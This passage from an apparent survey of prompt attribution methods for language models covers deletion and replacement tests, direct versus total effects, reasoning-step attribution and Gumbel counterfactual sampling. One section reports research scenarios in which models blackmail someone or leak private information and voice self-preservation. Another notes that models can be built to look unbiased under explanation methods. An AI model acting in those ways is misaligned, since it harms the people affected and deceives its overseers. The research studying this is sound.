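In the first row, the same attention weights look excellent under one method and worse than random under the other. Gaps that large were unusual. On short texts the median was 1.7 points, and the choice of method changed the verdict in 5 of 28 comparisons, with 55% as the threshold for positive evidence. The test also alters four fifths of the text, which is more than most prompt attribution does. Neither method leaves normal English. For example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous seductive" after deletion and "gorgeous a seductive an" after replacement.

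Researchers disagree about whether replacing a word with a mask token cleanly removes it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) changes "He is a green hand" to "He is a [MASK] hand" and describes the result as free of the artefacts that unfamiliar inputs cause. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says a mask means "no information here" only to a model that learned to fill in masks during training, and that models trained to predict the next token have no equivalent. The evidence favours the second view. Masks worked well for BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to fill them in. But in *ICE*'s tests on GPT-2, which predicts the next token, attention's win rate fell from 59.8% with deletion to about 13% with two kinds of placeholder.

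Placeholders can also push a model towards a particular answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In their main example, an image classifier correctly finds a brain tumour, then switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. They measured the bias by how far the mix of predicted answers shifts when parts of the inputs are missing. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS". Across images, text and tables, changing the type of replacement gave inconsistent results. A simple linear correction to the model's output scores often matched or beat retraining.

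Their measure may count some reasonable behaviour as bias, since a model that has lost most of its evidence should perhaps give the most common answer. The correction also works better for questions with a few possible answers than for open-ended text. Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can overfit when there are as many options as tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

More natural replacements don't always work better. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) scored the meaningful words in a prompt over many combinations. They deleted words, replaced them with neutral words that GPT-4o mini suggested, or replaced them with antonyms. To test the scores on film reviews, they deleted each review's top-scoring word and measured how much the probability of its original sentiment changed.

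| How words were taken out during scoring | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.281 | 0.247 |
| Neutral word | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| Antonym | 0.297 | 0.232 |
| Random choice of word, for comparison | 0.132 | 0.133 |

The best method differs between the models, but all three methods do about twice as well as chance. The evidence is indirect because a separate classifier judged the edited reviews. In a second test, on prompts designed to make Mistral-7B produce harmful text, the attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time. Deleting the top-scoring word cut this to 24.2% when the scores came from deleting words and to 28.1% when they came from substituting neutral words. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a neutral word is ambiguous, which is one reason they also tried antonyms, but many nouns don't have an antonym.

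### Side effects of removal

Deleting part of a prompt also shortens it and moves every later token to an earlier position, even when the remaining text is good English. If a model writes longer answers to longer prompts, its answer may change because the prompt is shorter rather than because of what was deleted. Deleting an unrelated passage of the same length is a useful control. *One Fact, Many Places* used a similar control, hiding equal areas of irrelevant text.

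Deletion can also leave words that refer to nothing, or to the wrong thing. Suppose a prompt reads "The doors open at noon. Lunch ends at 2 pm. The meeting starts an hour after that." Without the second sentence, "that" seems to mean noon, and a model asked when the meeting starts could reasonably answer "1 pm". The deleted sentence did contribute to the original answer, "3 pm", but deleting it both removed information and made the prompt give the wrong time for the meeting.

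Replacing part of a prompt can also change how the tokenizer splits the remaining text. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) gives an example from models trained on DNA. Researchers had tested attributions by replacing individual letters in a DNA sequence with N. For a model whose tokens cover several letters, replacing 20 to 50 letters made the tokenized sequence 1.28 to 1.67 times as long. The test therefore measured the combined effect of losing those letters and changing how the rest of the sequence was tokenized.

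Hiding words from attention avoids most of these problems, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it for that reason. The words stay in place, but other tokens can't attend to them. The researcher has to hide them from the rest of the prompt as well as from the response. If the tokens of the question can still attend to "Answer in French", the instruction may still affect the response through them.

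In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found that part of a prompt can influence the response indirectly, through other tokens. They gave two models descriptions of ethical disputes and added a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model. To locate the suggestion's influence, they trained a small module to edit the model's internal state so that its predictions matched those it would make with the suggestion added or removed. The edits that mattered most were often at the words of the question and at filler tokens such as indentation and line breaks. When the researchers copied the original model's activations at those tokens from one prompt to the other, its predictions shifted accordingly. Cutting the direct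 link from the suggestion to the response would therefore not remove the influence that passes through those tokens.

### Choosing the segments

A researcher also has to decide how much text to remove at once. Deleting "French" from "Answer in French" leaves "Answer in", which is an incomplete instruction. Deleting the whole sentence leaves a normal prompt but can't show which word mattered.

The size of the removed segments can greatly affect results. *Surrogate Fidelity* tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no questions about a passage. For pairs of these models, it measured how much of the variation in one model's leave-one-out scores the other's could explain. The median was 0.451 when the segments were sentences and 0.168 when they were single words. Agreement on the answers themselves was about 0.72 in both cases, so two models could give the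 same answer even when it depended on different words.

For sentences, the agreement of 0.451 is well above chance (0.175, from shuffling the scores) and far below the limit set by noise (at least 0.913, from repeating the measurements on the same models). The drop for words doesn't show that word scores are wrong, because models may really depend on different words. Some of the drop could also come from differences in how models handle bad grammar, since most single words have little effect on the answer and deleting one often breaks the sentence. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

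The effect of a deletion depends on the kind of segment removed as well as its size. The researchers split up the whole prompt, including the question and the instruction to reply only "true" or "false". Deleting the question changes the task, while deleting a sentence of the passage removes evidence. The study tried to predict the size of one model's scores from how far each deletion moved another model's internal state. These predictions explained 42.5% of the variation for passage sentences and only 10.8% when instructions and questions were included. But leaving out the instructions and questions changed the agreement between scores by less than 0.05, so they don't explain why the agreement was low.

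Agreement was higher when one sentence strongly supported the answer. In the third of prompts where this support was strongest, Qwen 2.5-14B picked out the passage sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Sentences may therefore be a reasonable unit when most of the evidence is in one sentence, but a poor one when it is spread across several.

### Causes that are not segments

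Some features of a prompt that affect a response aren't in any one segment. A rude tone may run through every sentence. The order of the documents, the prompt's length, or something the user left out may also matter.

Order and length are easy to test in principle, because a researcher can rearrange the documents or pad the prompt with irrelevant text. Testing an omission requires adding the missing information. If a model gives the wrong meeting time because the user never mentioned her time zone, no deletion will reveal the cause, but adding the time zone will. The choice of foil is again important, because a prompt leaves out countless things and the user might have been expected to say only a few of them.

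Tone and subject are harder to remove. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) discuss a classifier that judges the sentiment of a news article about Donald Trump. They want to know whether the classifier reacts to the politician or to the adjectives. Deleting Trump's name doesn't remove him as a subject, because a classifier could probably still tell from the rest of the article who it is about. His presence also affected which adjectives the writer chose. A real counterfactual would be the article as it would have read if it were about someone else, but at the time Feder and colleagues considered such texts too hard to generate.

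They changed the model's representation of the text instead:

1. Take the language model on which the classifier is built and train a second copy of it.
2. During this training, penalise the copy for keeping information about the chosen concept, such as the politician.
3. Reward it for keeping related concepts that should stay the same, such as the adjectives.
4. Compare the classifier's predictions using the original representation with its predictions using the altered one.

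They tested this on the effects of adjectives, topics, gender and race, and compared the estimates with results from pairs of texts that differed only in the concept. The method doesn't need such pairs to work, but it does need access to the model and further training. It also compares two versions of a model, which is less direct than giving one model two prompts.

Language models have since made the rewriting much easier. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses this approach to study reward models, which score responses for use in training. A language model first identifies the words connected with an attribute, such as attention to privacy risks. It then rewrites the response around those words to move the score in the opposite direction. Repeating this for many attributes can show, for instance, that one reward model is more sensitive to privacy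 than another.

The same approach would work for a rude prompt, with a polite version as the replacement. But the polite version may also be longer or clearer, and then the comparison no longer isolates tone. A second rewrite that keeps the rudeness and changes only the wording gives some idea of how much rewording alone affects the response.

### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Nothing inside a model determines which replacement is correct, and the French instruction scored 0.02 or 0.97 depending on which one the researcher chose. Someone with an interest in the result could exploit this. Sridhar and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can design a model to appear unbiased on the unnatural inputs that explanation methods use, which hides its reliance on race or gender.

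The conclusion is too strong, because the two scores don't contradict each other. The model would have written French without the instruction, and it would also have written German if told to. Which of these facts matters depends on the user's question. If she is thinking of deleting a paragraph to save space, deletion is the right test, even if the shorter prompt is unnatural, because that is the prompt she would send. A lawyer who wants to know whether a date in a contract affected the advice should change the date. *Surrogate Fidelity* likewise recommends choosing an intervention that fits the behaviour under study.

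This works less well for a user who only wants to know what a sentence did. She has no particular alternative in mind, so deleting the sentence, replacing it with a placeholder and replacing it with a neutral sentence are all attempts to represent its absence. If these methods give different scores, the differences are a kind of measurement error. *ICE* sensibly recommends testing at least two methods and treating disagreement as uncertainty. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends comparing attribution methods only when the changes to the text are identical.

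That advice shouldn't extend to replacements used to answer different questions. Averaging the 0.02 and the 0.97 for the French instruction would give 0.495, which describes neither the result of removing the instruction nor the result of changing it to German.

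## What counts as the response being explained

After deciding how to remove an instruction from a prompt, a researcher still has to decide what to measure in the response. Deleting the instruction can make the model's original wording very unlikely but leave its advice unchanged.

### Four ways to measure one deletion

Suppose a prompt contains a timetable showing that the train is faster than the bus, the instruction "Be brief", and a question about how to get to the airport. The model responds "Take the train." These invented numbers give the probability of each possible response.

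| Response | Full prompt | Without "Be brief" | Without the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the train." | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| "I would recommend taking the train." | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "Take the bus." | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| "I would recommend taking the bus." | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

If the researcher measures the probability of the exact text "Take the train.", the instruction "Be brief" matters more than the timetable, because deleting the instruction cuts that probability from 0.85 to 0.05. If she measures how often the model recommends the train, "Be brief" doesn't matter, because the rate is 0.90 with or without it. Deleting the timetable lowers that rate to 0.50.

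She could also compare the whole distribution of responses, all four rows at once. This can reveal effects that comparing only the exact text would miss. For instance, a segment could make the model suggest cycling instead of the bus but leave the probability of "Take the train." at 0.85.

Finally, she could ask whether this particular answer would still have recommended the train. She can't tell from the rate alone, because it would stay at 0.90 if every run kept its recommendation, but also if some runs switched from the train to the bus and equally many switched the other way.

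The right measure depends on what the user cares about. Someone catching a plane cares about the recommendation, while a company editing its chatbot's tone cares about the wording. Scoring the exact text takes one run per altered prompt, but estimating a rate takes many samples and some way of classifying them. With 100 samples, an estimated rate of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

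### The model's own earlier words

The probability of each token depends on the response so far, so the model's earlier words affect what a researcher can learn by deleting part of the prompt. Suppose a user asks in English when the meeting starts and adds "Answer in French", and the model responds "La réunion commence à 15 heures." The researcher deletes the instruction and scores the saved response, treating each word as one token.

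| Word | Probability with the instruction | Probability without it, earlier words kept | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| La | 0.90 | 0.001 | 6.80 |
| réunion | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| commence | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| à | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| heures | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

Almost the whole score comes from the first word, because after "La" the model continues in French with or without the instruction to do so. The total is still correct for the complete response, which becomes about 970 times less likely without the instruction. But a researcher who scored only the end of the response would conclude that the instruction had no effect there, even though the model would write entirely in English if she deleted the instruction and generated a new response.

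The **direct effect** of a segment on a later part of the response is its effect when the model's earlier words stay the same. The **total effect** also includes any influence that passes through those earlier words, so measuring it requires the model to write them again. For example, to measure a segment's total effect on the probability that the response's second sentence is in French, a researcher would have the model rewrite the first sentence too.

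| First sentence of the response | With "Answer in French" | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written anew each time | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 (total) |
| Kept in French | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 (direct) |
| Kept in English | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 (direct) |

The direct effect depends on which earlier words she keeps. It is small after a French sentence and large after an English one, because after English the instruction gives the model a reason to switch. A user deciding whether to delete the instruction needs the total effect. The direct effect is more useful for finding out whether the model still relied on the instruction when it wrote the second sentence.

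### Reasoning before the answer

Many models write pages of reasoning before they answer, so a segment of the prompt can affect the answer indirectly, through that reasoning, at many points. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, measured some of the direct effects. They kept a model's reasoning the same and added a remark to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. In separate tests, they kept the instruction the same and randomised the reasoning.

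On addition problems, the remark lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 99.8% to 82.6%, while random reasoning barely changed it. On multiplication problems, the remark did not lower accuracy, but random reasoning cut it from 81.6% to 4.0%. GPT-4 apparently needed its written steps to multiply but not to add.

Fu and colleagues consider reasoning ideal if the answer depends on the reasoning and not directly on the instruction. GPT-4 met this standard on two of six tasks, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 met it on five of six.

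However, text with a direct effect near zero can still influence the answer indirectly. DeepSeek-R1 first produces a long stretch of thinking and then writes out its steps for the user. Replacing the thinking with random text lowered its accuracy on addition by only 0.2 percentage points, but the written steps were left in place and may already have contained the results of that thinking. Similarly, a misleading remark with no direct effect can still change the answer by changing the reasoning, which these tests kept constant.

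### Attributing each step to the ones before it

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a method called AttriCoT that scores the influence of every part of the prompt and of the reasoning on everything after it. They divide the prompt into S units and the output into T units, such as sentences or reasoning steps. For each output unit t, they use the equation

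Lₜ = γₜ + Σ αₛₜ xₛ + Σ βₖₜ yₖ + uₜ

Here Lₜ is the log-probability of unit t given everything before it, averaged over its tokens. Each xₛ is 1 if prompt unit s is present and 0 if not, and each yₖ does the same for an earlier output unit. The weights α and β are the scores, γₜ is a constant, and uₜ covers whatever the other terms leave out. The method has three steps:

1. Delete one unit of the prompt or output and leave the rest in place.
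2. Run the model once on the remaining text and record the log-probability of every output unit.
3. After repeating this for every unit, fit the weights by linear regression.

One run measures the effect of a deletion on all later units, so the method needs only S + T runs, plus one for the original text unless its log-probabilities are already saved. A variant also deletes random pairs, which doubles the number of runs.

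With the standard deletions and no penalty on large weights, each fitted weight is a leave-one-out score. It measures a direct effect, because the text between the deleted unit and the scored unit stays in place. Unlike in an ordinary linear causal model, multiplying the weights along a path doesn't give the indirect effect, because each equation predicts how likely a unit is, while its inputs record only whether earlier units are present.

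Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The five datasets were GSM8K and MATH500 (mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 fields) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). For each output unit, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with those that the method ranked highest, and measured how far the unit's log-probability fell. Higher scores mean larger falls. The alternatives were to ask a language model to rank the units and to use a masking method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). These are the results on GSM8K:

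| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT, twice the runs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Masking, better version | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model, best result | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT beat masking in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, though the two were nearly tied on ZebraLogic. Doubling the runs added less than 1% on GSM8K. AttriCoT's lead over masking is probably due partly to the choice of outcome. AttriCoT estimates changes in the log-probability of the original text, which the test also measures, while masking estimates how far the whole distribution over next tokens shifts.

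The scores also suggest that the prompt's influence, relative to that of the earlier output, was high at the start, fell as the reasoning developed, and usually rose again between about 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models may be checking their answers against the question, but they haven't yet tested this.

### Why some researchers resample

Bogdan and colleagues wanted to know how a reasoning step affects the final answer, including through later steps. One existing approach was to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. This can miss the effect of a sentence that leads to the right answer only after further calculation.

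They therefore let the model continue and, for each sentence, compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept the sentence with those from 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only continuations in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original. They measured a sentence's importance as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two groups' distributions of final answers.

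They applied this to 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. Calculation steps seemed most important when they forced immediate answers, but sentences where the model made plans or reconsidered earlier steps mattered more when they resampled. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. The chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point missed the improvement because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

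Resampling measures a total effect. To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The two measures had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which have less text between them to carry indirect effects. Some disagreement is expected because only the total effect includes indirect effects, but sampling noise and the unfamiliar state that blocking creates could also contribute.

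In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) give two further reasons to resample. A model may repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the deletion seems to have no effect even if the idea matters. It may also ignore or correct an inserted sentence that it would not have written. In scenarios where models could blackmail someone or leak private information, handwritten sentences meant to discourage this behaviour, and sentences borrowed from other reasoning, had effects near zero on average. Sentences that the model produced at that point had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

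To deal with repetition, Macar and colleagues resample until an idea stays out of the reasoning and count the attempts. They then measure how much the final behaviour changes when the idea is absent throughout. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence made almost no difference. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. They note that this doesn't rule out an influence of self-preservation that never appears in the text.

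Requiring an idea to stay absent can also introduce selection bias. It keeps only the continuations in which the model didn't write the idea again after the change, and these may differ in other ways that affect the answer. If an idea disappears mainly when the model abandons blackmail for some unrelated reason, the idea will look more important than it is.

Resampling also takes far more computation than AttriCoT. The solutions Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence would come to about 14,400 for an average solution. AttriCoT would need 144 runs plus one for each unit of the prompt, and none of them would generate text.

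### How a hint travels through the reasoning

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study part of a prompt. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the beginning of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish it 100 times.

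Moving more of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint made the model give the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. This is evidence of an indirect effect, because the hint could act only through the text it had influenced. But any reasoning that ends in an answer is likely to make the model give that answer, even if the model wrote the reasoning without a hint. Moving unhinted reasoning that reached the same answer would show how much of the increase to attribute to the hint.

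An applicant's name can have a similar effect. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview job applicants, keeping the résumé the same but changing the name to suggest different genders and ethnicities. In a statistical analysis, differences in what the model's reasoning mentioned accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men. This figure is based on associations between sentences in the reasoning and decisions, so it is weaker evidence than the hint experiment.

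### What this response would have been

Resampling with a different prompt shows how often a model would give each answer, but not what a particular sampled response would have been under that prompt. What would have happened to that one response is a question at Pearl's counterfactual level, and answering it requires keeping the sampling randomness fixed while changing the prompt.

Two groups proposed a way to do this independently: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Both use the Gumbel-max method, which picks a token as follows:

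1. Take the log-probability of each token.
2. Draw a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution. A computer can do this by drawing u between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log u).
3. Add each token's random number to its log-probability and pick the token with the largest total.

This method chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so it is an ordinary way to sample. Its advantage is that the random numbers can be saved and reused with a different prompt.

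Suppose a user asks for a one-word suggestion of what to drink, and the prompt includes the line "It is seven in the morning". The model's probabilities are 0.3 for "tea", 0.5 for "coffee" and 0.2 for "water". Without the line, they are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with the line | −1.20 | −0.69 | −1.61 |
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Total with the line | −0.70 | **0.21** | −1.91 |
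| Log-probability without the line | −0.92 | −1.61 | −0.92 |
| Total without the line, same noise | **−0.42** | −0.71 | −1.22 |

The model produced "coffee", and without the line it would have produced "tea". If the noise for "coffee" had been 2.00 instead of 0.90, the model would have produced "coffee" with or without the line. For a longer response, the software saves separate noise for each position. Once one token changes, the probabilities of later tokens change too, so the responses with and without the line can increasingly differ even with the same noise.

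Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator while the model writes. Ravfogel and colleagues can also start from existing text whose noise nobody saved. They sample noise that would have produced that text, then reuse it to generate a counterfactual version. Many noise values would have produced the same text, so it can have several counterfactual versions.

### What the experiments found

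Chatzi and colleagues mostly changed words in the response instead of the prompt. Llama 3 8B had written a sad story about a Captain Lyra. When they changed her name to Maeve and reused the same sampling noise, the story began the same way but ended happily. In a larger test, they asked two models 2,000 questions and changed two randomly chosen tokens in each answer, one at a time. The rest of the answer stayed closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew new noise.

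They also used the method to separate direct and total effects. Llama wrote census records for fictional people, giving each person's sex before their occupation and income. To find the direct effect of sex on income, they changed the sex and kept every other attribute that came before income. To find the total effect, they changed the sex and let the model rewrite everything after it. Both effects were moderate. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men. This wasn't visible in the original records, where men and women had the same median income.

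Ravfogel and colleagues regenerated text with an altered model while keeping the sampling noise the same. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and regenerated 500 passages that began with the opening words of Wikipedia sentences. Few of these passages should have involved the Louvre, but the new versions still differed from the originals by roughly 10–15% in edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. Other ways of altering a model had larger side effects. In 75 passages that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the new versions moved it to Rome, and some also changed unrelated details.

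### Other noise, other counterfactuals

Instead of using the Gumbel-max method, the software could give each drink a segment of a line from 0 to 1, as long as the drink's probability, and pick the drink whose segment a random number lands on. The order of the drinks on the line doesn't affect how often each one is picked, but it can affect which drink is picked when the prompt changes and the random number stays the same.

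Suppose the model output "coffee" when the prompt included the line about the morning. The table shows what the model would have output without that line under four ways of sampling.

| Way of sampling | Still coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| One random number; order coffee, tea, water | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| One random number; order tea, water, coffee | 40% | 0% | 60% |
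| Separate noise for each prompt | 20% | 40% | 40% |

All four give the same probabilities with the line and the same probabilities without it, so running the model more times can't reveal which is correct. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) makes the same point about medical treatment, where doctors may ask whether a patient would have lived under another policy. In the paper's example, the observed outcome is as likely under the new policy as under the old one, but one ordering replaces it with an outcome that has become less likely.

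To rule this out, they proposed counterfactual stability, a condition under which an outcome may change only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor. Gumbel-max meets this condition, but so do some other methods. Ravfogel and colleagues add that Gumbel noise is the only option if each token has a fixed score, every token's noise comes independently from the same distribution, and the largest total wins. They defend that model of choice mainly by citing its long use in decision research. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

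If the software used Gumbel-max sampling and saved its noise, there is a definite answer to what it would have produced from a different prompt. But the user probably wanted to know how her prompt affected the response, and she has no reason to care how the software draws its random numbers.

Some conclusions hold for every way of sampling. The model outputs "coffee" in 50% of runs with the line and 20% without it. So without the line, at most 20 of every 50 "coffee" responses could have stayed the same, and at least 60% would have changed. We can't tell from the probabilities alone whether a particular response would have changed.

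*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) recovers the noise from a student's essay and reuses it under a prompt that asks for a version with a different score. Multiplying the noise by a larger number keeps the new essay closer to the original. The method is useful for teaching, but any multiplier other than 1 changes the model's sampling probabilities, so the result no longer shows what the model would ordinarily have written.

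### Keeping the meaning instead of the word

Reusing noise favours the original token, which can be a mistake if the token's meaning depends on the prompt. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, option 2 would have meant facing it. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 with the lion too, even though its choice with the bear was cautious.

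One solution is to sort actions into categories, such as cautious and courageous, and keep the noise that affects the category instead of the token. The method infers which category the agent would have chosen in the new situation, then picks an action that fits. It needs only samples from the model, and either an expert or another language model can define the categories. In tests on a text game, short biographies and online comments, it preserved the meaning of the original action better than reusing noise for each token did. The method was designed to preserve that meaning, so the tests don't show that the categories were the right ones. It still needs an assumption about how chance affects the category.

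For the airport question, the categories could be "recommends the train" and "recommends the bus". Then "Take the train." and "I would recommend taking the train." would count as the same response, and deleting "Be brief" wouldn't count as changing the response. A user who asked for a short answer might prefer categories that also distinguish brief responses from long ones.

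## What prompt attributions help people predict and check

An attribution makes a model more interpretable only if it helps someone understand the model better. Researchers can test this by checking whether readers get better at predicting how the model would respond to a changed prompt, or at catching the model's mistakes.

The accounts of contribution support different predictions. In the repeated-fact case, a user can predict the result of every deletion from the minimal sufficient sets, but not from leave-one-out scores or Shapley values. None of the three would help her predict the answer if she changed the time in note A to 4 pm.

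### Predicting the effect of an edit

Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour on changed prompts. Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2023. It is useful because nobody usually knows the true causes of a response, so there is nothing to compare an explanation with directly. Most tests of this kind have used hints that researchers planted in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted to test explanations of behaviour that arises in ordinary use, and built a pipeline called CHIVE to find it:

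1. Take a large set of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sample 30 responses to each.
2. Have an AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
3. Have the investigator run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
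4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One investigation examined a mistake that Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, made about a function in a 50-line animation script. The function, randomNum, has two parameters named "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by the first, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said it returns 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause.

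| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both names replaced, with "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" replaced, with "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" replaced, with "offset" | 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Rest of the script deleted | 93% |

This resembles the two-part case, because replacing either name removes most of the error. The table also counts against explanations that sound just as plausible, such as the length of the script, because the error is at least as common without the rest of the script. Deleting a name would have been a poor test, since a function with a missing parameter name is broken code.

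Karvonen and colleagues took up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim was that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by 15 or less, and left out edits in between. The false claims are hard to recognise because each began as a hypothesis that the investigator thought worth testing.

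### Three tools that didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test tools that read a model's activations. An AI predictor read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features.

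The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
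| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's results, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools' outputs usually described both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs included the causal link for only three of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

The autoencoder's descriptions could also mislead. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, although changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

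Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read the network. They excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. This rules out ablation, so the result doesn't show whether leave-one-out scores or ContextCite's scores would have helped.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can edit the prompt and see the result doesn't need to predict it. They defend the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it treated the prompt as a likely evaluation without saying so. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, that is a reason to trust it less on questions without them. But the test may be a poor stand-in, because they selected behaviour caused by a specific feature of the prompt that an edit could isolate.

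Users also need prediction because a long prompt allows too many edits to try them all. They have to try a few and predict the effects of the rest. ContextCite's linear datamodeling score tests such predictions by comparing the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. But a formula makes the predictions in ContextCite, and an AI model makes them in CHIVE, so neither test shows what a person could predict.

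### Verifying, pruning and finding planted text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores on three practical tasks. To verify an answer, they gave the model that wrote it only the highest-scoring sentences and asked whether the answer followed from them. If the sentences that caused a statement don't support it, as with the clinic leaflet, the statement is more likely to be wrong. They tested Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches paired with Wikipedia articles. On both, the model distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones substantially better when it read only the selected sentences than when it reread the full documents.

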